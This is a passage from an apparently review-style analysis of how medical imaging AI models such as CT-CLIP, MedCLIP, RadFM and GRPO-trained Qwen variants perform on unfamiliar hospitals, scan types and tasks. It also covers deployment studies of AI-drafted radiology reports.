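The baseline is also uncertain, because a second experiment by Filvantorkaman and Piri found lower accuracy on the original VQA-RAD test data. Robust-MMR scored 80.4% and CPRD 78.2%, which are three and five points below their respective in-domain scores in the first experiment. With these baselines, the drops would be only 1.5 points for Robust-MMR and 3.1 for CPRD. Robust-MMR loses less accuracy either way, but the size of its advantage depends on which baseline is right.

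### CT models in other countries

In *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026) trained CT-CLIP, a contrastive model, on chest CT scans and reports from 20,000 patients at one hospital in Istanbul. They tested it on 1,304 other patients from the same hospital and on two US collections, RAD-ChestCT (3,630 scans) and one from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (1,024 scans).

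CT-CLIP detected 18 abnormalities without task-specific training. Hamamci and colleagues compared it with CT-Net, a conventional classifier that they retrained on labels from the Istanbul data. CT-CLIP's average AUC was higher than CT-Net's by 0.102 in Istanbul, 0.085 on RAD-ChestCT and 0.087 in Pittsburgh. The researchers give the AUCs themselves in a chart.

CT-CLIP's stable lead over CT-Net is good evidence that a model can learn features from reports that remain useful in another country. Both models could still have become much worse on the new data, so the lead doesn't show that CT-CLIP's performance fell only a little. The lead shrank by about 0.016, which means CT-CLIP's performance fell slightly more than CT-Net's. That figure is approximate because RAD-ChestCT lacks one of the 18 labels and merges two others.

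CT-CLIP did worse outside Istanbul in another of their tests, where it had to find scans with abnormalities similar to those in a given scan. It did about six times as well as chance in Istanbul and three times as well on RAD-ChestCT. Hamamci and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of abnormalities, which also changes the score expected by chance.

The cut-offs for scores that need them, such as accuracy and F1, were chosen using 10% of each test collection, including the US ones. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it fits each model's cut-offs to the new hospital's scans. A hospital in Pittsburgh that downloaded CT-CLIP would need its own labelled scans to do the same. Without them, it would have to rely on the Istanbul cut-offs, and the published scores don't show how well those would work.

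The same study also includes an unusually direct external test of RadFM. Two radiologists in Zurich and one in Istanbul rated reports by RadFM, CT2Rep and CT-CHAT on 150 scans from an Istanbul hospital. They scored the reports from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had written each one. Unlike RadFM, CT2Rep and CT-CHAT had been trained on data from that hospital.

| Radiologist | RadFM | CT2Rep | CT-CHAT |
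|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, first | 0.55 | 2.66 | 3.44 |
| Zurich, second | 0.91 | 2.52 | 4.10 |
| Istanbul | 0.86 | 2.74 | 4.52 |

The three raters agreed on the ranking despite working in different countries, although three are too few to reveal national differences in judgement. RadFM scored below 1 out of 10, which means that its reports on these scans were almost useless. Its developers' radiologists had given it 2.87 out of 5 for answering questions about cases from a familiar source, though the tasks and scales differ.

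CT-CHAT's lead over RadFM is partly due to its training on scans from the same hospital. Hamamci and colleagues also picked 50 scans on which an automatic score rated CT-CHAT's report as poor, 50 as average and 50 as good, a mix that may have raised CT-CHAT's average compared with a random sample. Both advantages are smaller in their other comparison, where CT-CHAT still beat RadFM and CT2Rep at naming the abnormalities in RAD-ChestCT.

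Merlin is a Stanford model for abdominal CT. In *Merlin*, Blankemeier, Cohen and colleagues (2024) reported an average F1 of about 0.74 for zero-shot detection of findings on scans from the training hospital, and 0.65 on scans from elsewhere. The drop is substantial, but Merlin still did better than the general-purpose contrastive models in the same comparison.

Yamamoto and Kikuchi (2026) later tested Merlin and CT-CLIP at a hospital that was new to both models. In *TotalFM*, they had trained their own model on scans and reports from seven Japanese hospitals and used 5,611 patients from an eighth for testing. TotalFM processes each organ separately. The test measured whether each model could match the scan of each organ to the correct one of two sentences, one describing an abnormality and the other a normal organ.

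| Organ | CT-CLIP, F1 | Merlin, F1 | TotalFM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.612 |
| Heart | 0.574 | 0.694 | 0.824 |
| Aorta | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| Oesophagus | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.761 |

TotalFM's F1 averaged 0.708 on the six organs it shared with CT-CLIP, which averaged 0.515. On the 14 it shared with Merlin, TotalFM averaged 0.692 and Merlin 0.650. Half the cases for each organ were abnormal, so a program that always chose the abnormal sentence would have an F1 of 0.667. Merlin's average is below that and TotalFM's is only slightly above it. Accuracy would have helped here, because F1 alone cannot show how often the models were right. A model that misses many abnormalities but raises few false alarms can also score below 0.667.

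For the older models, the test data differed from the training data in more than the hospital. TotalFM received Japanese sentences and images cropped to the organ, as in its training. CT-CLIP and Merlin received whole scans, along with sentences that a language model had translated into English. CT-CLIP had learned only from scans without contrast agents, whereas the Japanese data included several contrast phases. Merlin may have scored low on lungs because it was trained on abdominal scans, which show only the lowest part of the lungs.

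Yamamoto and Kikuchi did not publish an F1 score for TotalFM at its training hospitals, so any drop in F1 at the new hospital is unknown. They did compare it with Merlin on test data from both countries. On the Japanese data, TotalFM had the higher AUC for 25 of 30 findings. On Merlin's test data, the two were roughly level, though Merlin tended to be better for the aorta and lungs. Each model did relatively better in the country where it was trained. TotalFM did so even though the Japanese test hospital was new to it, perhaps because all eight hospitals contributed to the same national database and wrote their reports in Japanese.

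### Drafted reports in daily use

Some hospitals already use generative models to draft reports. Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) describes a system that drafts a report for each X-ray, which the radiologist then checks and edits. Across 12,000 X-ray interpretations, documentation became 15.5% more efficient, with no loss of accuracy or quality. The prospective study followed radiologists in their normal work at one US health system from November 2023 to April 2024.

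The researchers also tested whether the model could flag a dangerous, unexpected pneumothorax. Among 97,651 studies, it flagged 72.7% of those that contained one and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. That is about 100 false alarms, which seems manageable over several months. But the model missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases, so a radiologist could not assume that a study without an alert was safe.

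Northwestern built the model itself, so the study is strong evidence that such a tool can help at the institution that made it, but it provides no evidence about whether the tool would help at a hospital that buys it.

Two conference presentations from December 2025 are each limited to one organisation. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes the live use of AI-drafted CT reports at one health system. It covered 52,230 studies, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest, and made reporting almost a quarter more efficient. Carey's *Large radiology practice likes generative AI report tool* describes a model that a large practice developed from its own archive and ran on every new chest X-ray for two weeks. The researchers compared its reports with the radiologists' on 155 findings, and the radiologists considered it useful for deciding which images to read first and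 for checking quality.

Reader studies fall between these live studies and tests of a model alone. HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* describes one from Mass General Brigham in Boston, in which five radiologists read 758 archived X-rays with and without AI-drafted reports. The images came from a public collection covering 2009 to 2017. PadChest, a Spanish collection, covers the same years, so the patients may well have been Spanish. According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, the drafts cut the radiologists' average reading time by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Their sensitivity for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, also rose from 77.7% to 87.4%.

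This time saving was much larger than Northwestern's 15.5%, but the models, the ways of measuring time and the work all differed. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* quotes an editorial pointing out that the model considered a single X-ray, with no earlier images and little clinical context. In practice, a radiologist also opens old scans and reads the referral, and a draft based on one image does not shorten those tasks.

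### Regulatory clearance and the limits of external tests

US regulators had cleared few products based on these models by 2025. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 530 radiology algorithms by then. Citing an earlier review, they say only one of these, Aidoc's CARE1, was built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A hospital that drafts reports with its own model is therefore using something quite different from the typical cleared product, which performs one narrow task.

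Yi and colleagues also summarise a review of nine studies of report writing with language models. None of the nine included external validation. Hallucinations (statements with no basis in the image or record) appeared in 44% and missing details in 66%, which matches four and six of the nine studies. They found the same weakness in research on systems that combine several AI models, where most studies were retrospective and took place at a single centre.

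More external tests would help, but they could not replace studies of actual use. A retrospective external test measures how often a model's output agrees with a reference answer on stored images, while a deployment study measures what happens when people work with the model. If a drafted report omits a pleural effusion, a retrospective test counts one error. In practice, the radiologist may add the effusion in a few seconds, or may trust the draft and miss it. The harm done by the same model could therefore vary with how carefully each department checks drafts.

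The cases a hospital receives also differ from those in a test set. Researchers often remove poor images, rare examinations and cases with unclear labels, but a hospital has to process them all. Scanners and software also change over time, so a model that worked at a hospital in January may not work there in December. Yi and colleagues describe ReclAIm, a system that monitors image classifiers for such declines. It detected performance drops of up to 40.6% in eight of 18 models, and further training restored them to within 2% of their original level. This training requires labelled local cases, which many hospitals would have to produce first.

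In a review summarised in AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beihang University propose that live studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians working with the model, and collect data on reporting time, repeat examinations and patient outcomes. They also want developers to validate a model again after each update, and warn that a general model may still do worse than a specialised one on a clearly defined task.

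Deploying a model does not replace testing it at outside hospitals. Northwestern's study measured how a model affected radiologists' work, but only at the institution that supplied its training data. CT-CLIP was tested in the United States, outside the country where its training data was collected, but radiologists did not use it in treating patients. A hospital that wants to buy a model needs a prospective study in which radiologists use it on every eligible patient at several sites that supplied no training data.

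## Tests on types of scan and tasks the model was not trained for

MedCLIP was trained only on chest X-rays, while RadFM was trained on many types of scan but only a few kinds of question. Outside researchers have tested the released versions of both models beyond these limits, and both did poorly without further training. MedCLIP did about as well as guessing on most unfamiliar types of image, and RadFM answered none of 102 questions about brain scans correctly. Both did much better after further training on labelled examples of the new task, which suggests that the zero-shot scores underestimate what the image encoders capture.

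### MedCLIP on microscope slides, skin and eyes

*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 general and medical VLMs on ten datasets. The researchers tested MedCLIP on the six diagnosis datasets zero-shot, with a linear probe, and after LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Where a layer would multiply its input by a matrix $W$, it now uses

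$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might have 1,000 rows and eight columns, and $A$ eight rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

The table gives AUCs, with ordinary CLIP for comparison.

| Test set | Type of image | MedCLIP, zero-shot | MedCLIP, linear probe | MedCLIP, LoRA | CLIP, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
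| Camelyon17 | Microscope slides of lymph nodes | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| HAM10000 | Close-up photographs of skin | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| FairVLMed | Laser scans of the retina | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GF3300 | Images of the retina | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| PAPILA | Colour photographs of the retina | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

CheXpert resembles MedCLIP's training data, since it comes from Stanford, as did a large share of the training images. Zero-shot CLIP scored only 0.41 on CheXpert. On four of the other five sets, MedCLIP's zero-shot AUC was close to or below 0.5.

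The PAPILA results are too uncertain to interpret because the test used only 56 images. The 95% confidence interval for MedCLIP after LoRA runs from 0.31 to 0.81.

MedCLIP's zero-shot score on CheXpert differs between versions of the paper. It is 0.906 in the revised version and 0.483 in an earlier one. The lower score would mean that MedCLIP did no better than chance on the type of image it was trained on. The higher score is much more plausible because it fits the independent zero-shot results for MedCLIP on Boston X-rays. The linear probe scores differ too, and are higher in the earlier version, but in both versions the probe did far better than prompting on unfamiliar images.

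### The features transfer better than the link to text

On the five datasets without X-rays, MedCLIP's AUC averages 0.50 for zero-shot classification and 0.74 with a linear probe. Both tests use the same frozen image encoder, so its embeddings must contain information about these diseases that zero-shot classification with the prompts does not use.

On GF3300, MedCLIP did reliably worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.38 (confidence interval 0.34 to 0.43). Swapping the two labels would raise the AUC to 0.62, so the prompts evidently rank the images by something related to the disease, but in the wrong order. MedCLIP's training aligned its text embeddings with chest images, and nothing in that training ensured that diseased eyes would match the disease prompt better than healthy eyes.

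The exception is Camelyon17, where zero-shot MedCLIP had an AUC of 0.76. PLIP, a contrastive model trained on microscope slides, scored 0.74. MedCLIP is unlikely to have learned to recognise cancer in lymph nodes from chest X-rays. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP with further training on radiology images, scored 0.33 on the same slides, about as far below chance (0.5) as 0.67 is above it. A plausible explanation is that the diseased slides differ from the others in something simple, such as how dark or crowded the cells look, which MedCLIP happens to associate with the prompt for disease and PubMedCLIP with the prompt for healthy tissue.

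The linear probe needed labelled images of the new type, 8,137 for the skin test, so a hospital without labels could not get the same result. It also cannot show where the useful features came from. The Swin version of MedCLIP's image encoder started from weights learned on everyday photographs, and that earlier training may have supplied most of the features that are useful on skin images. Probing the same encoder before and after its X-ray training would show how much the X-rays contributed, but Zhong and colleagues' comparison does not include this test for MedCLIP.

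The comparison with CLIP suggests that MedCLIP's training on chest X-rays helped little with other types of image. With a linear probe, CLIP beat MedCLIP by 7 to 15 percentage points on Camelyon17, HAM10000, FairVLMed and GF3300. MedCLIP had the lowest probe score of the eight contrastive models on each of the four datasets.

PubMedCLIP's probe scores on the four sets were all within about two points of CLIP's, even after further training on some 80,000 radiology images, so radiology training doesn't necessarily damage an encoder. MedCLIP's weaker features may come from its narrower starting point, since CLIP's training images were far more varied, or from MedCLIP's loss, which doesn't reward preserving distinctions outside the 14 listed findings. These results can't separate the two explanations.

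LoRA made almost no difference. Except on PAPILA, MedCLIP's scores after LoRA were within 0.01 of its probe scores, and CLIP's were even closer. Either the features were hard to improve with such a small correction or the training barely changed the encoders, so heavier fine-tuning might give a different result. After LoRA, MedCLIP led CLIP only on CheXpert, and that lead is uncertain because the test used 234 images and the confidence intervals overlap.

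Zhong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned general models transfer to unfamiliar types of image better than medical ones. Their results support this for MedCLIP, but less clearly for medical models in general. In diagnosis, only eight of 18 results from fine-tuned general models beat the best fine-tuned medical model for which the image type was new. MedSigLIP, a medical model trained on many types of image, had the highest probe score on four of the six datasets.

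### MedCLIP on CT and MRI

Microscope slides and skin photographs are very different from radiology images, and they are in colour, whereas X-rays are grey. CT and MRI scans are closer to MedCLIP's training images. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP on both kinds of image in *MedP-CLIP*, while evaluating their own model, which accepts a point or box marking the region of interest. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on whole images, without such marks. The last column shows the best score among the nine models compared.

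| Test set | Task | Classes | Guessing | MedCLIP | CLIP | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | COVID-19 on chest CT | 2 | 50% | 47.8% | 48.3% | 68.5% |
| ACL | Knee ligament injury on MRI | 2 | 50% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| ChestCT | Three lung cancers or normal, on CT | 4 | 25% | 25.5% | 26.6% | 37.9% |
| ACRIMA | Glaucoma in photographs of the retina | 2 | 50% | 45.7% | 57.6% | 59.3% |

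MedCLIP averaged 39.9%, below the 43.75% expected from picking classes at random, given that three of the sets have two classes and one has four. This doesn't mean that MedCLIP is worse than a model that ignores the images, because a model that always gives the same answer can score well below 50% if the classes are unequal in size.

Some of the other models may have given nearly every ACRIMA image the same answer. Five of the nine scored between 56.0% and 56.7%, a range of about four images out of 705. Such close agreement would be unlikely unless most of them had done this. Accuracy cannot reveal it, but the AUC would show whether the models ranked the images sensibly.

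COVID-CT is the most direct test of a change in modality. MedCLIP's developers had reported 80% accuracy for COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using prompts that described how the disease looks. On CT scans of the same disease in the same organ, accuracy fell by 32 points, to chance level. The wording of the prompts and the choice of patients may also have differed, so the change from X-ray to CT may not explain the whole drop.

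Peng and colleagues also tested the models on Br35H, a collection of brain MRI scans with and without tumours. On this two-class task, MedCLIP scored 48.6% and CLIP 52.9%. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers, scored 92.0% without any marks on the image. Zero-shot classification with prompts can therefore detect these tumours, so the method alone cannot explain MedCLIP's failure.

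### RadFM on brain scans

RadFM's training data included brain scans, so the task is more often new to it than the type of scan. In *VoxelPrompt*, Hoopes, Butoi and colleagues (2024) compared RadFM with their own system, in which a language model writes short programs that call image-analysis tools. They asked five kinds of question about lesions (abnormal areas) on brain MRI and CT scans and listed the possible answers in each prompt. The last column is calculated from the number of options.

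| Question | Options | Cases | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lesion brighter or darker than its surroundings? | 2 | 26 | 13 |
| Which part of the brain is it in? | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Which artery supplies the area damaged by the stroke? | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Does the lesion restrict the movement of water? | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Does it become brighter after a contrast agent? | 2 | 20 | 10 |

RadFM answered none of the 102 questions correctly. Random guessing would give about 40 correct answers. So would a program that gave the same answer to every question of one kind, because the researchers balanced the categories.

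RadFM's score of zero is too low to measure how well it reads scans. A model that guessed among the listed options without using the scan would almost certainly get some right. In all 102 cases, RadFM must have written something that the scoring did not recognise as the correct option. In their main experiment, Hoopes and colleagues counted an answer only if it matched the expected wording exactly. If they applied the same rule here, "the lesion appears bright" would be marked wrong where the expected answer was "hyperintense", the radiologist's word for bright.

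The researchers ruled out some other explanations. They ran each case in every possible orientation of the volume, in case the direction the head faced affected RadFM's answers. They also resampled scans to 64 slices, the maximum in RadFM's training. However, they resized each slice's width and height only to a multiple of 32 pixels, whereas RadFM's own software resizes every slice of a 3D scan to 256 by 256 pixels. An unfamiliar slice size might have made RadFM's answers worse, but it hardly explains why none was correct.

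OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 58.6% on the same questions, compared with about 41% for guessing. It received 2D slices centred on the lesion, which revealed the lesion's location. The comparison shows that a general-purpose model could follow the instructions, but not that it reads brain scans better than RadFM.

Hoopes and colleagues then fine-tuned RadFM on the five tasks, and its average accuracy rose to 87.1%. Their own system scored 89.0%, and classifiers trained separately for each task scored 89.3%. These differences are well within the uncertainty of a test with 12 to 30 patients per task. To fit the training into a single graphics card's memory, they had kept only the first eight layers of RadFM's language model, so choosing among a few short answers evidently does not require the rest.

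The jump from 0% to 87% could mean that RadFM, like MedCLIP, already had good image features and lacked only the connection to words. The evidence is weaker than MedCLIP's probe results because fine-tuning, unlike a linear probe, can change the image encoder, so some of the useful features may be new. Training the same network from random weights would have helped to show how much RadFM's earlier training contributed.

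### RadFM on chest CT

Gai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D-RAD*, tested RadFM on CT scans from the Istanbul collection used to develop CT-CLIP. RadFM had been trained on chest CT, but not on scans from this hospital or on several of the tasks. The benchmark has 33,910 questions about 1,304 patients. Some questions require a short description or a measurement, and the rest are multiple choice.

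For the multiple-choice tasks, the table compares RadFM with two other medical models that accept 3D scans, M3D (a 4-billion-parameter version) and OmniV. Gai and colleagues fine-tuned M3D but not RadFM, so the last column only indicates what fine-tuning might do for RadFM.

| Task | Guessing | RadFM | M3D | OmniV | M3D after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an abnormality is present | 50% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 28.7% | 82.4% |
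| Say whether it is new, persistent, resolved or never present | 25% | 44.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 49.3% |
| The same, given the findings of earlier scans | 25% | 43.0% | 24.3% | 24.2% | 74.8% |

On yes-or-no questions, all three models did worse than random guessing. RadFM scored 29%, down from 73% on yes-or-no questions about chest CT in its developers' tests. Much of this drop may reflect how often the correct answer is "no", rather than the change of hospital. RadFM's developers balanced positive and negative cases in training and testing, whereas Gai and colleagues asked about 18 abnormalities in every scan, and most patients have only a few of them.

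If "yes" is correct for 19% of the questions, a model can score 19% by always answering "yes" and 81% by always answering "no", without using the scans. The scores fit this pattern closely. A larger version of M3D scored 18.0% before fine-tuning. The smaller version rose from 40.3% to 80.9% after training on only 1% of the data, and the remaining 99% added less than two points. The 19% share is an inference from these scores, but if it is roughly right, most of the apparent gain could come from learning that "no" is usually correct. It would also mean that RadFM answered "yes" far too often, as a model trained on balanced data might.

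RadFM led the other models on the questions about change over time, and Gai and colleagues take this as a sign that it generalises better to such questions. It scored above the 25% expected from guessing, but the four answers are unlikely to be equally common. If "never present" is the most frequent, a model that picks it more often than the others will beat 25% without detecting any change. The version without earlier findings also requires information that a scan often cannot show. A completely healed lung may look the same as one that was never diseased, which helps to explain why even the fine-tuned model got only half of these questions right.

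Including the earlier findings in the prompt rules out two of the four answers. If no earlier scan showed the abnormality, the answer can only be new or never present; otherwise, it can only be persistent or resolved. A model that used this text and ignored the scan could therefore score about 50% by guessing between the remaining two. RadFM scored 43.0% with the earlier findings and 44.1% without them, so it apparently did not use them. Fine-tuned M3D rose from 49.3% to 74.8% with them, but part of that gain was possible without reading the scan any better.

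Gai and colleagues scored answers to the open questions with BLEU, which measures word overlap. RadFM scored 13.5 on abnormalities and 11.0 on general observations, slightly below the best of the other models. On measurements such as the diameter of a nodule, it scored 3.3. A low score was to be expected because RadFM's input does not preserve the true scale of a scan, but the smaller version of M3D and OmniV scored lower, at about 2.5. The larger M3D scored 16.0.

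Here fine-tuning worked more gradually. The smaller M3D's score on abnormalities rose from 16.3 to 20.5 with 1% of the training data, 29.4 with 10% and 39.7 with all of it. A gradual rise is harder to explain by a single habit such as answering "no". Some of it must still come from learning the style of the benchmark, whose questions and very short answers GPT-4o-mini wrote from the radiology reports. Eight graduate students with medical knowledge checked 600 of these question-answer pairs against the reports and found 91% consistent, or 96% after setting aside pairs with low quality ratings.

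### How much of the failure comes from the test itself

A contrastive model gives a similarity score for each class, so nobody has to interpret its answers. The main doubt about MedCLIP's scores is whether poorly worded prompts lowered them. Zhong and colleagues and Peng and colleagues each report one zero-shot result per model and dataset, not a range over different phrasings. Better prompts would probably have raised some of the scores, but in the developers' own tests of MedCLIP and CLIP, better prompts added only about three to five points of accuracy. On the skin images, the gap between prompts and probe is 25 points of AUC. Accuracy and AUC are not strictly comparable, but only an unusually bad prompt would account for the whole gap. A prompt also cannot help much if the text encoder was never trained to match the words in it with images.

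How answers are interpreted matters much more for RadFM. The developers' own rule picks the listed option closest in spelling to the model's reply. Under a rule like that, every reply in the brain-scan test would have counted as one of the options, and even a model that ignored the scans would probably have got around 40 of the 102 right. The scoring rule could therefore add about 40 percentage points without any medical skill. The rule alone cannot explain the further rise to 87% after fine-tuning, because a model has to use the images to do so well on balanced categories.

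Zhong and colleagues noted that comparing words penalises generative models that have not learned a dataset's style, so they had a GPT model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Fine-tuning still made a difference under this more lenient scoring. On SLAKE, whose questions cover CT, MRI and X-rays, the general model Qwen2.5-VL scored 86.3% after fine-tuning, while its fine-tuned medical counterparts scored between 72% and 74%. However, the GPT judge can also make mistakes about medical wording.

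A stricter method would use the model's word probabilities instead of its written answers. Researchers could give the model the scan and the question, compare its probabilities for "hyperintense" and "hypointense" as the next word, and take the more probable word as its answer. This would distinguish a model that cannot tell the two apart from one that can but words its reply differently. Researchers could also use the probabilities to calculate an AUC, which does not depend on how readily a model answers "yes".

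None of these four studies fitted a linear probe to RadFM's frozen embeddings, so RadFM has no result comparable to MedCLIP's 0.74 on unfamiliar images. The evidence that image features transfer better than the link between images and text is fairly strong for MedCLIP, because its encoder stayed the same and only the use of text changed. For RadFM this is still a reasonable guess, because fine-tuning changed its answer format, its baseline probability for each answer and possibly its image features all at once.

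## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

MedCLIP and RadFM each came from a single training programme, so tests by outsiders can show where the models fail but rarely why. Researchers can identify causes more easily by training copies of one model on different data and giving every copy the same questions. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly with small generative models. Training on one modality usually raised accuracy on others, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. However, the gains were much smaller when the model already answered such questions well, and many of the multiple-choice questions contained clues to the right option. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the models getting better at the test, not at reading unfamiliar images.

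### Learning from group-relative rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce reference answers word by word, as RadFM did. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers of its own, and training makes the better ones more likely. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R1*, used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question about an image. Lai and colleagues used groups of four.
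2. A simple program scores each answer. It gives one point for the required layout, with written reasoning followed by a letter, and another point if the letter is correct.
3. The program compares each score with the others in the group to get the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

If answer $i$ has the score $r_i$, its advantage is

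$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

In simplified form, training then maximises

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\pi(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\,A_i\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $q$ is the image and question, and $o_i$ is one of the $G$ answers. The fraction compares the answer's current probability with its probability before the update. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original version, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The full objective also limits the fraction's effect so that no single update changes the model too much.

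Suppose all four answers have the right layout but only one has the right letter. The scores are 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the advantage is about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen answers the model already gives at least occasionally.

The program does not check the reasoning or whether the model used the image. With four attempts per question, a model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once on 68% of questions, and training then reinforces whatever explanation came with the correct guess. The effects of lucky guesses should largely cancel out over many questions, but the reward still reinforces anything that predicts the answer, including a shortcut.

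### A grid of eight modalities

Lai and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose VLM from Alibaba with 2 billion parameters. They trained eight copies, each on a single modality, and tested every copy on all eight modalities. The questions came from *OmniMedVQA* (2024), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions built from 73 medical classification datasets. The images include X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, microscope slides, magnified photographs of skin (dermoscopy), photographs of the retina, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to make cross-sections of tissue such as the retina.

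Across the 64 results, accuracy averages 96.7% on the modality used for training and 66.1% on the other seven. The table lists accuracy by test modality. The third column gives the average for the seven copies trained on other modalities, and the fourth gives the lowest and highest of those seven results.

| Test images | Before training | After training on another modality | Range | After training on the same modality |
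|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 45.1% | 61.7% | 53.8–79.7% | 98.3% |
| MRI | 38.6% | 67.7% | 63.3–74.4% | 99.3% |
| X-ray | 39.3% | 75.1% | 70.5–80.6% | 95.9% |
| Ultrasound | 30.9% | 51.2% | 49.1–53.2% | 99.9% |
| Dermoscopy | 35.8% | 69.1% | 64.2–75.0% | 95.1% |
| Retinal photographs | 43.2% | 68.2% | 63.0–76.9% | 92.4% |
| OCT | 35.1% | 68.1% | 63.9–75.6% | 99.2% |
| Microscope slides | 36.9% | 67.6% | 66.1–71.5% | 93.5% |
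| Mean | 38.1% | 66.1% | | 96.7% |

Training on an unrelated modality raised accuracy by an average of 28 points, but accuracy was still about 31 points lower than after training on the modality being tested. Lai and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 69.9% and note that this is higher than the 68.05% of Qwen2-VL-72B, a much larger model from the same family that had no such training. Their average includes the eight results on modalities the smaller model had been trained on. Without those, its average is 66.1%, which is below the larger model's score.

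The transfer was also uneven. The copy trained on CT scored 80.6% on X-rays but only 51.9% on ultrasound, and the copy trained on X-rays scored 79.7% on CT. Accuracy on unfamiliar images varied much more with the type of test image, where averages ranged from 51% to 75%, than with the training modality, where the eight copies averaged between 64% and 69%. Ultrasound accuracy was about 50% whichever other modality the model had trained on, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored only 51% there, so the ultrasound questions are probably hard without specific training. These results give little support to the idea that the model carried over knowledge of density or anatomy between CT and X-rays because CT also uses X-rays.

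The 31-point gap reflects more than modality, because each modality comes from its own source datasets, so the hospitals, diseases and answer options change too. The 99.9% accuracy on ultrasound suggests that the model learned the few labels and typical images of particular datasets. Lai and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but do not say whether they kept each patient's images together. If slices of one scan are in both sets, the scores on familiar modalities are too high.

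Lai and colleagues also trained copies of the model on one type of question each and tested them on four others. Accuracy averaged 95% on the type they were trained on and 69% on the rest. The 69% includes questions that ask only for the modality, which every copy answered almost perfectly. Without those questions, the average is 62%. Accuracy on disease diagnosis, which makes up more than 60% of the benchmark, was 37% before training, 58% after training on other types of question and 98% after training on diagnosis.

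### Supervised fine-tuning and stronger base models

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average over the whole grid from 38.1% to 54.1%, while GRPO raised it to 69.9%. If the supervised copies reached about 95% on the modalities they were trained on, they must have averaged about 48% on the others.

In *MedVLM-R1*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B on just 600 MRI questions and tested it on 300 questions each about MRI, CT and X-rays.

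| Model | MRI | CT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 30.3% | 26.0% |
| Before training | 61.7% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on MRI | 94.0% | 54.3% | 34.0% |
| GRPO on MRI | 95.3% | 70.3% | 69.0% |

GRPO and supervised fine-tuning did equally well on MRI, but GRPO was 16 points better on CT and 35 points better on X-rays. With 300 questions per modality, these differences are much too large to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues say this is because supervised fine-tuning encourages models to memorise answers and take shortcuts.

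Part of GRPO's advantage is that it reduced accuracy on other modalities less than supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning on MRI lowered the model's X-ray accuracy by 19 points. In *KEPO*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-2B, and tested it on all eight modalities. Supervised training on 600 MRI questions left X-ray accuracy unchanged but cut ultrasound accuracy from 73% to 55%. After GRPO, ultrasound accuracy was still 73%. The model may forget less with GRPO because the method reinforces answers that the model itself produced and penalises drift from the original model.

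The newer base model, Qwen3-VL-2B, also had much less room to improve. Before further training, it averaged 70.6% on the seven modalities other than MRI, already higher than Med-R1's score on unfamiliar modalities after training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 67.6%, and GRPO raised it to 73.7%. A three-point gain on 2,100 questions is fairly weak evidence of transfer, especially from a single training run.

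Yang and colleagues got a larger gain, to 78.0%, with their own method. When all the model's answers to a training question fail, a larger "teacher" model that has the correct answer writes a hint, and the smaller model tries again. The smaller model also learns to match the teacher's word probabilities, but only on answers that earn a high enough reward. The teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 79.3% on the same seven modalities without any of this training. Some of the improvement may therefore be general skill learned from the teacher, although the training covered only MRI.

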